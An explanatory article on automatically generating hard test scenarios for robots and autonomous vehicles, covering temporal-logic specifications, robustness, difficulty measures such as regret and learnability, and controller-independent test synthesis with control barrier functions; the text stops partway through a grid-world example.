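# Automatic generation of hard tests for systems with safety and goal constraints

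## What is being tested, and what is a test?

Automatic test generation uses algorithms to choose the conditions under which engineers try out a system before they rely on it. It matters most for systems that must achieve a goal without breaking a safety rule, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, or a program that acts on a user's behalf. Many of these are cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical machinery interact over time.

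Test engineers have mostly designed demanding tests by hand. In *Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems*, Graebener, Badithela and colleagues (2024) give as examples the qualification tests of the DARPA Urban Challenge (a driverless car competition run by the US defence research agency), car companies' track tests, and simulated scenes that engineers recreate from crash reports. This work is slow and tends to produce difficulties that people have already imagined or encountered. The methods described here automate part of it.

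### The robot, the room and the tester's controls

In *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) work with a small wheeled robot that must cross a room to a goal without touching the moving obstacles in it. Assuming the units are metres and seconds, the room is a square two metres across and the robot drives at no more than 0.2 metres per second. It must come within 0.25 metres of the goal's centre and stay at least 0.175 metres from the centre of each obstacle.

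The system under test is the thing whose behaviour the tester wants to evaluate, here the robot with its body, motors, sensors and software. The controller, or policy, is the part that chooses actions, such as turning left, slowing down or waiting, based on what the robot observes. The tester partly decides where the system ends and its surroundings begin. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, treat an entire rover as the system under test in one case study, but in another, on lifts in tall buildings, they test only the algorithm that decides which lift answers which call.

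Akella and colleagues define the environment broadly: it covers the robot's surroundings and also the condition of the robot itself, down to any motor that has failed. They split it into three parts:

- *x*, the state of the system, such as the robot's position and heading;
- *d*, the test parameters, which the tester can model and set;
- *w*, everything that the tester cannot model, such as the friction of the floor, delays in signals and the exact constants of the motors.

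A test here is one setting of *d*. If each obstacle is a circle, three numbers describe it (two coordinates and a radius), so *d* has fifteen numbers for a room with five obstacles. The feasible test space, written *D*, is the set of all settings the tester allows.

The division between *d* and *w* can change. Akella and colleagues also consider tests that simulate a motor failure or raise the friction, which turn part of *w* into part of *d*. Stanford AI Lab lists sensor noise, the behaviour of other agents and the weather among the disturbances that a tester might control in simulation. No method can find a failure outside *D*, so a tester who varies only the positions of obstacles will not find out what the robot does on a wet floor.

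### Why the same test can end differently twice

Since a test fixes *d* and leaves *w* free, two runs of the same test can differ. On a real floor, the battery may have drained a little since the last run, or a wheel may slip. Using a simulator often does not remove this variation. Engineers call a test flaky when repeated runs give different results.

Valle and colleagues trace why runs of the same test differ for the Leo Rover, a mobile robot that steers using camera images and a neural network, in the widely used Gazebo simulator. The physics engine and the timing of events vary slightly from run to run. The network takes longer to process an image when the computer is busy, so the rover photographs slightly different spots and steers differently. Messages between its software components arrive with random delays. These differences build up as the rover drives and can change the verdict.

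The controller itself may also behave randomly. Valle and colleagues tested a robot arm controlled by GR00T N1.7, an Nvidia model that turns images and written instructions into movements. The model generates actions starting from freshly sampled noise, so the arm may grasp an object in one run and miss it in the next, even if the scene and the instruction are the same.

Flaky tests can be common. Valle and colleagues cite work by Amini and colleagues on simulated driving, in which up to 74% of the tests in some configurations were flaky by one of two measures. Rerunning the tests changed both the number of failures found and the scores that guide a search for failures. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) summarises a study by Osikowicz and colleagues, who judged about a third of the driving scenarios they ran in the simulator CARLA to be potentially flaky. They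 attributed this to unintended causes such as bugs and the rendering engine.

A single failing run therefore shows that the system *can* fail under *d*, but not how often. A robot that hits an obstacle in two runs out of thirty and one that hits it in twenty-nine have both failed the test, but an engineer would want to tell them apart. Valle and colleagues ran a candidate test thirty times by default before accepting that it reproduced a given failure. They also found that cutting a long failing test down to the stretch just before the failure often made the failure easier to reproduce, presumably because a shorter run leaves less time for random variation to change the outcome.

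### Writing down the task

A computer can judge a run only against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must achieve and what it must never do. The robot's task is a reach-avoid specification: reach the goal, by a deadline if there is one, and stay out of the unsafe set throughout. The usual notation comes from temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about time, and needs two operators. "Eventually", written **F**, means that a condition holds at some moment. "Always", written **G** (for "globally"), means that it holds at every moment. With a deadline of sixty seconds, the robot's task becomes

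**F**[0, 60] (the robot is in the goal region) ∧ **G** (the robot is clear of every obstacle)

where ∧ stands for "and". The numbers in brackets limit the period in which the condition counts. The "always" part has no such limit here, so a robot that reaches the goal and then backs into an obstacle has still failed.

The deadline lets a single run show that the robot failed to reach its goal. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) explains that one concrete run is enough to show the violation of a safety property (a bad event never happens), while showing that a good event will never come takes a formal argument. Without a deadline, a robot that has wandered for an hour might still arrive in the next minute. If the specification sets a deadline of sixty seconds, a recording of that length shows whether the robot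 arrived in time.

The same two operators can express many requirements. Corso and colleagues write the absence of a near mid-air collision as an "always" formula: two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The operators can also nest. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), the record of a yearly competition between testing tools, includes a benchmark in which a line of five cars must satisfy **G**[0, 70] **F**[0, 30] (gap ≥ 15). For every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between the last two cars must be at least 15 units at some point in the following 30 seconds.

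Akella and colleagues assume that the specification is satisfiable, meaning that the robot could succeed in at least one arrangement of goal and obstacles. A particular arrangement may still be impossible, for instance when obstacles wall off the goal.

### Robustness: by how much a run passes or fails

Pass or fail is a coarse verdict. A robot that misses an obstacle by a millimetre and one that misses it by half a metre have both passed, yet the near miss is obviously the better clue to where trouble lies. Robustness is a signed number that captures the difference: positive when the run satisfies the specification, negative when it violates it, and larger in size the wider the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules for computing it:

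- for a simple condition at one moment, take the margin by which it holds;
- for **G**, take the worst margin over the period;
- for **F**, take the best margin over the period;
- for "and", take the smaller of the two values.

Suppose the robot faces one moving obstacle, and a recording gives the robot's distances to the centres of the goal and the obstacle at four moments. The goal margin is 0.25 minus the distance to the goal's centre. The clearance margin is the distance to the obstacle's centre minus 0.175.

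| Time (s) | Distance to goal (m) | Goal margin | Distance to obstacle (m) | Clearance margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | −0.95 | 0.600 | 0.425 |
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.55 | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.325 |

The best goal margin is 0.10, at six seconds, so that is the robustness of the "eventually" part. The worst clearance margin is 0.05, at two seconds, and that is the robustness of the "always" part. The smaller of the two is 0.05: the robot passed, with five centimetres to spare. Now let the tester shift the obstacle's path so that it comes within 0.125 metres at two seconds. The clearance margin there drops to −0.05, and so does the robustness of the whole run. The robot still reaches the goal, but it has failed. (Four snapshots could easily miss the closest approach, and the models in the ARCH-COMP benchmark use a step of a hundredth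 of a second.)

The time limits matter as much as the distances. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. With one set of pedal inputs, the car reaches 119.6 in that period, so the run passes with a robustness of about 0.4, even though the car goes above 120 shortly afterwards. With another set, the car reaches 120.2 within the 20 seconds and the run fails by about 0.2.

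Robustness has three weaknesses. First, "and" keeps only the smaller value, so the robot would still score 0.05 if it had stopped in the exact centre of the goal. Second, Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical values can dominate the score, so a formula that mixes metres with engine revolutions may reflect the choice of units more than the danger. Third, and most importantly, robustness is a property of a run, which depends on both the test and the system. A cautious controller and a reckless one will score differently among the same obstacles, and whether a low score makes the *test* hard depends on which of several competing definitions of "hard" is used.

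### Verification, falsification and test synthesis

One use of a specification and a test space is verification, which means proving that the system satisfies its specification for every allowed disturbance *d* in *D*. A proof is the strongest result available, but it requires a mathematical model of the system. Corso and colleagues also note that methods that consider every possible execution often scale poorly to large problems.

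Falsification is the search for a single *d* under which the system fails. The tester looks for the lowest robustness value and stops on finding one below zero. A failure is easy to check once found. Teams in the ARCH-COMP competition submit the inputs that produced their failures, and an organiser confirms that those inputs violate the requirement. An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret. Confidence in the system grows as more runs pass, but there may be a failure in a part of *D* that the search never reached.

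Test synthesis means constructing demanding tests, sometimes without access to the controller. Graebener and colleagues describe it as complementary to falsification. A falsifier usually starts with a well-defined scene and adjusts its parameters. Their method chooses the scene's high-level structure, such as which passages to block and when, and a falsifier can then adjust the details. Their tests steer the system into a difficulty that the tester has chosen and hidden from the system, such as running low on fuel, while leaving it a way to succeed.

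A system can be tested while it is still under development. Bloem, Fey and colleagues (2018) computed tests for this purpose from the specification alone in *Synthesizing Adaptive Test Strategies from Temporal Logic Specifications*. On a safety-critical component of a real satellite system, their tests detected bugs that random testing rarely finds.

Akella and colleagues go further and argue that what is difficult for a system should not depend on its controller. Their method computes tests from the robot's dynamics using control barrier functions, which are mathematical certificates that a system can remain in a safe region. Their argument is partly right, because a gap too narrow for the robot's turning circle is a problem for any controller. But controllers can also have faults that an analysis of the dynamics will not reveal. For example, a programming error might make the robot freeze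 whenever two obstacles line up, even if that arrangement looks easy.

### Static tests, reactive tests and what the tester knows

In a static test, the tester fixes *d* before the run. In a reactive test, *d* changes in response to what the system does. For example, an obstacle moves to block the left-hand passage only if the robot heads for it. An obstacle that moves on a fixed timetable does not make a test reactive, because it follows the same path whatever the robot does.

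Graebener and colleagues let a test environment combine static obstacles, which restrict the system for the whole test, reactive obstacles, which the tester can switch on and off, and dynamic agents, such as a second robot. They want tests to react because a tester who does not know the controller cannot predict which way the robot will go, and a script written for one route may show nothing if the robot takes another. But a reactive test is a rule for choosing *d*, so two robots that take the same test may meet different obstacles, which makes their scores harder to compare.

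How much the tester knows about the system also varies. In black-box testing, the tester can run the system and observe the results but does not reason about its internals, because they are unknown or too complicated. Corso and colleagues note that, by this standard, a large neural network is a black box even to someone who has all its weights. White-box methods use a full description of the system, and grey-box methods lie in between.

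Knowledge of the controller is distinct from knowledge of the machine. Graebener and colleagues call their approach grey-box because it uses a model of the moves available to the system, but not the strategy that chooses among them. A black-box falsifier usually needs no equations of motion but has to run the actual controller repeatedly.

### Why not simply test at random?

The simplest way to test a controller is to run it repeatedly with random obstacle positions until a collision occurs. This works well enough when failures are common, but Corso and colleagues describe it as inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare, as they tend to be in a mature system.

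Suppose the robot fails in one arrangement out of ten thousand. A random tester then needs ten thousand runs on average to see one failure, and has about a 37% chance of seeing none in that many. Valle and colleagues had to simulate their rover in real time, one run after another. At thirty seconds per run, ten thousand runs done that way would take about three and a half days. Khandait and colleagues report that some industrial models take hours for a single simulation. Even at one hour each, ten thousand runs would take more than a year. Flakiness adds more runs, since a failure that appears once may need many repeats before anyone can rely on it.

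Most of this effort gives the tester very little information. A run that clears the obstacle by five centimetres and a run that clears it by forty both count as passes, and the random tester ignores the difference when it draws the next arrangement. Search algorithms use that difference to choose the next test, because a near miss strongly suggests where to look for a failure.

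## What makes one test harder than another?

To search for hard tests, a computer needs a difficulty measure, which is a function that scores tests by how hard they are. The computer looks for tests that maximize or minimize this score, so the choice of measure determines which tests it finds. Researchers use at least six kinds of measure, and these can rate the same tests completely differently.

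Suppose a robot must cross a warehouse to a goal zone several metres wide, which allows margins of two metres. The tester runs it ten times in each of three layouts. In Test A, shelving seals off the goal. In Test B, the only way through is a gap slightly wider than the robot. In Test C, the floor is open, but a shiny patch near the goal causes a sensor error and the robot stops short.

| Test | Best achievable margin | System's average margin | Passes | Regret (best minus actual) | p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate |
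|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sealed goal | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B: narrow gap | +0.1 | −0.1 | 4 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| C: confusing patch | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0 of 10 | 2.3 | 0 |

The best achievable margin, which a tester rarely knows, is the average robustness that the best possible controller would achieve with the same robot. Test B's average is negative despite the four passes because the failures are larger in magnitude. For example, four runs at +0.05 and six at −0.2 would average −0.1.

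### Low robustness

The most direct measure is how badly the system under test does. If ρ(π, *d*) is the average robustness of the system with controller π on test *d*, the hardest test is the one with the lowest value:

*d*\* = argmin over *d* of ρ(π, *d*)

According to Akella and colleagues, the leading falsification tools S-TaLiRo, Breach and VerifAI all set up their search this way. The tester needs a specification and a way to run the system, usually a simulator, but doesn't need to know what a better controller would do.

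By this measure Test A is the hardest, at −0.5, but every controller fails Test A, so we learn nothing about this one from its failure. The same problem arises when training agents on generated environments. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) describes an approach in which a "teacher" program builds environments that minimise the learner's score, which rewards the teacher for making them unsolvable. One remedy is to restrict the search. *Towards Better Test Coverage* (Graebener, Badithela and Murray, 2022) also scores the difficulty of a run with a number, but considers only tests that always leave the system an opportunity to meet its specification.

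### Little progress open to any safe controller

Akella and colleagues score a test by what the machine could do, whatever software steers it. Their measure applies to one moment, when the system is in state *x*:

*M*(*x*, *d*) = max over *u* in *U*(*x*, *d*) of *v*(*x*, *d*, *u*)

Here *u* is a command to the motors, *U*(*x*, *d*) is the set of commands that keep the robot safe, and *v* measures how quickly a command brings the robot closer to its goal. A low *M* means that even the best safe command makes little progress toward the goal. The tester needs a model of how the robot moves and a barrier function for each part of the specification.

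This measure can also favour impossible tests. Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues (2020) introduced the approach in *Formal Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems based on Control Barrier Functions*. They prove that if some test leaves the robot with no safe command, the optimiser will choose such a test. The later version deliberately keeps this rule and counts these tests as the worst case.

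Test A is impossible in a different way, because the robot can stay safe indefinitely but never reach the goal. While it is far from the shelving, it can drive towards the goal at full speed, so *M* is high and the test looks easy. Akella and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, their tests may be the hardest at each moment without being the hardest overall. Optimising over whole sequences of commands would fix this, but for most machines that problem is much harder to solve, and it is difficult even to tell whether a solution exists.

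The best achievable margin in the table is the same idea applied to a whole run. By this measure, Test B is the hardest of the tests that some controller could pass, with a margin of 0.1, compared with 2.0 for Test C.

### Few safe options

A related measure asks how much room the system has left. Althoff and Lutz, in *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, use the drivable area of a car. They compute every state the car could reach, discard those from which a crash is unavoidable within the time considered, and measure the area of road that the remaining states cover. If *A*(*d*, *t*) is this area at time *t*, they look for the traffic situation that minimises

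∫ *w*(*t*) (*A*(*d*, *t*) − *A*ref(*t*))² d*t*

where *A*ref is a target area and the weight *w* lets the tester stress some moments more than others. The target is above zero, so the search aims for a tight situation and not a hopeless one. In *Generating Critical Test Scenarios for Automated Vehicles with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Klischat and Althoff set the target to a chosen fraction of the area that the car would have on an empty road.

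In one example, three other cars at an intersection initially barely restrict the car under test. The algorithm varied each car's starting position, speed and acceleration, nine numbers in all. After 22 minutes of computation, it produced a scene in which a car from the left ignores the right of way while braking, forcing the car under test to brake hard or swerve to the right. A simpler score, the time to collision, follows only one assumed path for each vehicle. Klischat (2023), in *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles*, criticises such scores because they do not cover the variety of ways a scene could unfold.

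On a map divided into cells, the equivalent is the number of routes to the goal that share no passage. This equals the smallest number of passages the tester must block to cut off the goal.

A robot with few options does not always face a hard choice. In a straight corridor, it has little room but an obvious way forward. A robot with plenty of room may still be unable to complete its task. Klischat and Althoff's constraints cover collisions, the road and traffic rules, but they don't include a destination. Their method ensures that a collision-free path exists, and the robot in Test A has many such paths.

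### Regret

Regret compares the system with the best that anyone could do on the same test:

Regret(π, *d*) = *V*(π\*, *d*) − *V*(π, *d*)

*V* is the expected score and π\* is the best controller for that test. Test A has no regret, because no controller could score higher than −0.5. Test C has the most regret, at 2.3, compared with 0.2 for Test B.

Ranking tests by regret almost reverses the everyday meaning of "hard". Test C ranks first because it ought to be easy. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes regret as a way to prioritise the easiest levels (the training literature's word for tests) that the agent cannot currently solve.

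The measure requires the best possible score, which is seldom available. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) describes computing it as intractable in all but the simplest tasks, and reports that two widely used approximations did not track what they were supposed to.

A regret score also means little unless the tester says what information the ideal controller has. Teoh and colleagues cite work by Beukman and colleagues showing that an agent can have high regret on a level where it already does as well as its limited observations allow. Test C could be such a case. If the patch defeats the sensor itself, a margin of 2.0 may be possible only for a controller that knows the true layout of the floor. Among controllers that receive the same faulty readings, the best margin might be −0.3, and the regret would then be zero.

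### An intermediate success rate

If the system passes a test with probability *p*, the score *p*(1 − *p*) is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to zero when the system always passes or always fails. Test B scores 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the other two tests score zero.

Rutherford and colleagues, who call this score learnability, give three justifications for it:

- *p* is the chance of a successful run to learn from and 1 − *p* is the room for improvement, so their product is the expected improvement;
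- in two simple settings, earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues derived the formula mathematically, showing that picking the highest score at each step is the greedy way to improve the learner;
- the product is also the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the system is.

The same pattern appears in the training of language models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a learning speed proportional to (*p*(1 − *p*))^1.5 when answers are graded without errors. This speed also peaks where the model is right half the time. Noisy grading can move the peak, but only to another intermediate value.

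This score measures how useful a test is for learning, rather than how hard it is. A test that the system passes nine times in ten scores 0.09, and so does a much harder test that it passes only once in ten.

The score requires only repeated runs, with no model or ideal controller. It needs many runs, as Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. A test with a true pass rate of 20% will still produce ten straight failures about 11% of the time. The pass rate alone also cannot distinguish Test A, which is impossible, from Test C, which is possible. Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the learner has never solved, which would discard both tests.

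Picking out the levels with the worst results from a few runs also makes them look harder than they are. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) reports a simulation of 2,000 levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and only four runs. The worst quarter appeared, by chance, to have a success rate of 0.19. Choosing the levels from one set of runs and scoring them on another brought the estimate back to 0.49. The same error can affect any difficulty measure that relies on noisy runs, including robustness.

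### Results from many systems

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, infers the difficulty of a test from the results of many systems. In its simplest form, each system *j* has an ability θ*j*, each test *i* has a difficulty *b*i, and

Pr(system *j* passes test *i*) = σ(θ*j* − *b*i), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

A system whose ability equals the test's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of results.

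AI researchers have mostly used the method to analyse benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, applied it to 25 benchmarks. For most of these, they ran 12 language models of widely varying size up to 32 times on each question. They prefer the method to a simple failure rate because difficulty should also reflect how capable the failing models are. This matters when systems have taken different tests, because a test that half of the strong systems fail is harder than one that half of the weak systems fail. But if every system takes every test equally often, the simplest version of the method ranks the tests in the same order as their failure rates and changes only the spacing between them.

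The small number of systems is a weak point. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a warning by Jiang and colleagues that even 30 test takers are too few to estimate the properties of individual tests well. Sun and colleagues found that their estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time, which is reassuring, but stable estimates can still be inaccurate.

A fitted difficulty can also hide why systems fail. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) lists feasibility, strictness, familiarity and noise among the factors that a fitted difficulty may reflect. If twenty makes of robot took the three warehouse tests, all would fail Test A, and the model would rate it as very hard without indicating that it was impossible. Test C would look easy if the other robots had better sensors.

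Another approach is to define difficulty mathematically in advance. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) does this for sequence puzzles using Kt, roughly the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence plus a penalty for the program's running time. Kt doesn't depend on which systems take the test, but no comparable formula is available for a warehouse test.

### Should difficulty depend on the controller?

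Akella and colleagues argue that a test's difficulty should not depend on the system being tested. There are good practical reasons for this view. Klischat observes that the scenarios a falsifier selects always depend on the system it was testing, which makes them a poor basis for comparing that system with another, or with its own next version. Klischat and Althoff add that a crash does not show that a situation was critical, since the driver might easily have avoided it, and that a good driver may get through a critical situation unharmed.

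One objection is that testing exists to find the faults of this particular system, and test C exposes one that a measure based only on the robot's movements would miss. Adding the shiny patch of floor to the test parameters would not help, because it does not change which movements are possible. The measure *M* also takes the robot's true state as input, whereas a controller has only sensor readings, so *M* does not account for sensor errors. This fits poorly with the purpose Akella and colleagues give for test generation, which is to uncover problematic behaviour in the real system.

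They were also not fully independent of the controller at first, because the 2020 method estimated its barrier functions from recordings of the system succeeding at its task while the controller under test steered it.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the score is split in two. By the definition of regret,

system's score = best achievable score − regret

The controller's score is the best achievable score minus its regret, which gives −0.5 = −0.5 − 0 for Test A, −0.1 = 0.1 − 0.2 for Test B, and −0.3 = 2.0 − 2.3 for Test C. The best achievable score depends only on the situation, while regret also depends on the controller being tested. Akella and colleagues are right that a claim about how demanding a *situation* is should rest on the best achievable score. But that doesn't mean testers should search only for situations where this score is low, because a controller's faults show up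 in its regret. Their paper also makes the weaker claim that a controller-independent search is useful alongside the usual kind, and the example supports that.

### Hard tests and likely tests

None of the six measures estimates how often a situation will occur, which depends on where people use the system. For example, the same robot may encounter shiny floors daily in one warehouse and never in another.

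Suppose one trip in a hundred crosses a confusing patch and one in ten thousand meets a narrow gap. In a million trips, the robot would meet 10,000 patches and fail at all of them, if the ten failures are representative. It would meet 100 gaps and fail at about 60. If the frequencies were swapped, gaps would cause about 6,000 failures and patches 100, but the difficulty scores in the table would be the same. Some search methods combine difficulty with frequency to look for the most likely failure, but they need a model of how probable each situation is.

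### Which measure suits which purpose?

For debugging, low robustness is the natural choice. Klischat notes that falsification often needs fewer scenarios to find a failure than testing with a fixed set. If a tester can estimate regret, it helps decide what to repair first. An engineer should look into Test C before Test B and spend no time on Test A.

A score of zero for Test C would be a bad mistake in debugging but is reasonable in training, because a learner that never succeeds on the test may get no reward to learn from. Rutherford and colleagues found that training on levels with a high *p*(1 − *p*) beat existing methods, including those meant to maximise regret, in four simulated domains. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* explains that this score may also suit driving because rewards there come mainly from rare events, such as reaching the goal or colliding, which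 makes estimates of regret noisy.

To compare systems, testers need to give them all the same tests, with difficulties that don't depend on any one system's weaknesses. Testers can use the drivable area and the barrier measure to produce such tests before running any system, and item response theory to grade them afterwards if enough systems have taken part. The mix of easy and hard tests also matters. Sun and colleagues point out that two models may do equally well on easy questions and very differently on hard ones, so a benchmark of mostly easy questions will show a tie. In 10 of their 25 benchmarks, the difficulties differed from an even spread by an average of at least a tenth of the full range.

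Certification, in which a regulator or customer decides whether a system is safe enough to use, is the most demanding use of tests. Controller-independent measures help because every applicant gets the same hard tests. If some controller could pass a test, then failing it is the system's responsibility. But passing hard tests does not establish an accident rate. Klischat describes methods for estimating one, which draw scenarios from recordings of ordinary traffic in proportion to how often they occur. The failures found by a falsifier are less suitable for this purpose, because the search deliberately selects failures.

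## How can a tester compute the hardest test without knowing the controller?

A tester who does not know the controller cannot predict its commands, but needs only a model of how the machine moves to compute *M*, the fastest progress any safe command allows. Akella and colleagues build each test by choosing the obstacles that make *M* as small as possible.

In a 2023 preprint, later published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in April 2025, Akella and colleagues extended the 2020 method to machines that move in discrete steps, tests that look several steps ahead, and restricted sets of tests. They also prove that a hardest test always exists under certain assumptions.

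### Control barrier functions

The method needs a mathematical description of "safe", which a control barrier function provides. This is a function *h* of the machine's state that is zero or positive when the machine is safe and negative when it is not. It also comes with a limit on how fast *h* may fall. In every state, there must be some command *u* for which

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe region *h* is zero, so it may not fall any further. Far from the edge it may fall quickly. A machine that starts in the safe region and always follows commands that meet this condition will stay there.

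Engineers mostly use these functions to build controllers. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns their use on an F-16 jet, and *Safety-Critical Control Under Timed Reach–Avoid Specifications* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to design controllers for the same kind of task that Akella and colleagues test. Akella and colleagues instead use the functions to find where a safe controller would have the least freedom.

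A small example shows how this works. A robot stands at the origin and has to come within 0.25 metres of a goal centred at (2, 0). It can move in any direction at up to 1 metre per second. There is one round obstacle with a radius of 0.3 metres, and the tester chooses its centre, *o*. If the robot is treated as a point, a suitable safety function is

*h* = |*x* − *o*|² − 0.09

which is zero when the robot touches the obstacle, because 0.3² = 0.09. Let α(*h*) = *h*. Then *h* can lose at most its own value per second, so it takes at least 0.69 seconds to halve and never quite reaches zero.

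### The fastest safe progress

The set *U*(*x*, *d*) contains the safe commands, which are those that meet the barrier condition for every obstacle. In the example, *M*(*x*, *d*) measures progress as the robot's speed towards the goal, *u*₁.

Suppose the tester puts the obstacle at (1, 0), halfway to the goal:

- the safety function is *h* = 1² − 0.09 = 0.91;
- driving towards the goal at speed *u*₁ changes *h* at a rate of −2*u*₁;
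- the barrier condition is −2*u*₁ ≥ −0.91, so *u*₁ can be at most 0.455.

*M* is therefore 0.455, less than half the robot's top speed. With the obstacle at (0.5, 0), *h* is 0.16 and falls at the rate *u*₁, so *M* is 0.16. Moving the obstacle sideways to (0.5, 0.2) raises *M* to about 0.54, because the robot can steer away from it and still make progress.

This calculation does not use the robot's controller, so the result applies to every controller that respects the barrier condition. With the obstacle at (0.5, 0), no such controller can approach the goal faster than 0.16 metres per second at that moment, and a bad one may do much worse.

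The limit depends on α, which the tester chooses. With α(*h*) = 10*h*, the robot may approach obstacles much faster, and neither of the two positions on the direct line slows it down. The obstacle then matters only if its centre is within about 0.42 metres of the robot. A controller that drives fast and stops late might break the stricter limit set by a smaller α without ever hitting anything, so *U*(*x*, *d*) can leave out harmless commands. Akella and colleagues recognised this in 2020 and multiplied *h* by 100 in their simulations, explaining that a large factor assumes less about how the system behaves. "Controller-agnostic" is therefore partly a matter of degree, because the tester does not need to know the controller, but choosing a small α still assumes a cautious one.

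### How the tester chooses

The test synthesiser, the rule that turns the robot's state into a test, is

**T**(*x*) = argmin over *d* in *D* of [max over *u* in *U*(*x*, *d*) of *v*(*x*, *d*, *u*)]

where *v* is the rate of progress. This is a minimax problem: the tester minimises the maximum that the robot could achieve. To run a test, the tester

1. observes the robot's current state;
2. works out the best safe command for each candidate arrangement of obstacles;
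3. picks the arrangement in which that command achieves least;
4. repeats this as the robot moves.

Because *d* depends on the state, the result is a reactive test.

Step 2 is fairly easy for many machines. Akella and colleagues assume that commands enter the equations of motion linearly, as wheel speeds and motor torques often do, and have simple upper and lower limits. For a fixed state and test, finding the best safe command is then a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Step 3 can be harder because *M* may have several separate low points across the test space. In 2020, Akella and colleagues suggested solving the problem in advance for a sample of states and interpolating between the answers, which is faster but gives suboptimal tests.

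When an arrangement allows no safe command, Akella and colleagues set *M* to a constant no higher than any value it could otherwise take, so that the arrangement counts as the worst case. In the example, this happens when the obstacle's centre is within about 4.4 centimetres of the robot, because the robot is already inside the obstacle and cannot get out as fast as the barrier condition requires.

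When the test parameters include motor failures or friction, the tester puts *d* into the equations of motion and computes *M* in the same way. For example, a steady drift of 0.3 metres per second away from the goal would reduce *M* on an empty floor from 1 to 0.7.

The formula for *U*(*x*, *d*) treats the obstacles as standing still, although the tester keeps moving them. The doctoral thesis *Reliable Controller Synthesis* (Akella, 2023) gives a more general definition of a barrier function, with an extra term for changes over time, but its test synthesiser does not use this definition. For example, if the obstacle at (1, 0) is moving towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, accounting for this motion lowers the fastest safe progress from 0.455 to −0.045, so the robot has to back away.

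The basic method also does not limit how fast obstacles can move, so an obstacle's computed position can jump across the room from one moment to the next. Akella and colleagues suggest treating the obstacles' positions as part of the state and letting the tester choose how the obstacles move.

### A test that looks hard now may be easy overall

*M* describes a single moment. The table compares *M* with the length of the shortest path from the robot to the centre of the goal. On an empty floor, this path is 2 metres long.

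| Obstacle's centre | Fastest safe progress, *M* (m/s) | Shortest collision-free path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), on the robot | no safe command | none; the run starts in a collision |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.16 | 2.12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.455 | 2.09 |
| (2, 0), on the goal | 0.98 | none |

An obstacle that covers the whole goal region prevents the robot from ever completing its task. By *M*, however, this obstacle is nearly harmless, because it is two metres away at the start and the robot can set off at 98% of its top speed. The obstacle at (0.5, 0) is far worse by *M*, but it adds only 12 centimetres to the trip. The robot has to move sideways first, which *M* counts as no progress.

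Akella and colleagues concede this local-versus-global problem. In the example, the tester who follows *M* would never choose the one position that permanently stops the robot without touching it.

Recomputing the test as the robot moves helps to some extent. Suppose that the obstacle can move at any speed but must stay at least half a metre from the robot, measured to its centre. The tester will keep the obstacle exactly half a metre ahead of the robot, on the line to the goal. The robot then never approaches the goal faster than 0.16 metres per second and needs at least 11 seconds to arrive, instead of less than two. It therefore fails if the deadline is five seconds but can still pass if the deadline is sixty. *M* does not include the deadline, so it is the same in both cases.

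Optimising over whole sequences of commands is harder because the effect of each command depends on where the earlier ones have taken the machine, so for most machines the inner problem is no longer a linear program. Another approach is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which Chen, Li and Yin describe as a basis for designing controllers for reach-avoid tasks. It uses the solution of a partial differential equation to represent a whole set of states, such as those from which the machine can still reach its goal safely. It would therefore identify a state from which the robot can no longer succeed, even if the robot could set off quickly. However, the usual numerical methods need a grid over all the state variables, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

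### Looking at the whole map

A barrier function can also hold information about the rest of the room. Akella and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot on a ten-by-ten grid. The robot can move left, right, up or down, or stay where it is, and the tester places one obstacle. With only five commands and at most a hundred tests, a computer can try every combination. A command is safe if it does not take the robot onto the obstacle, and progress is the increase in the goal's barrier function from one step to the next.

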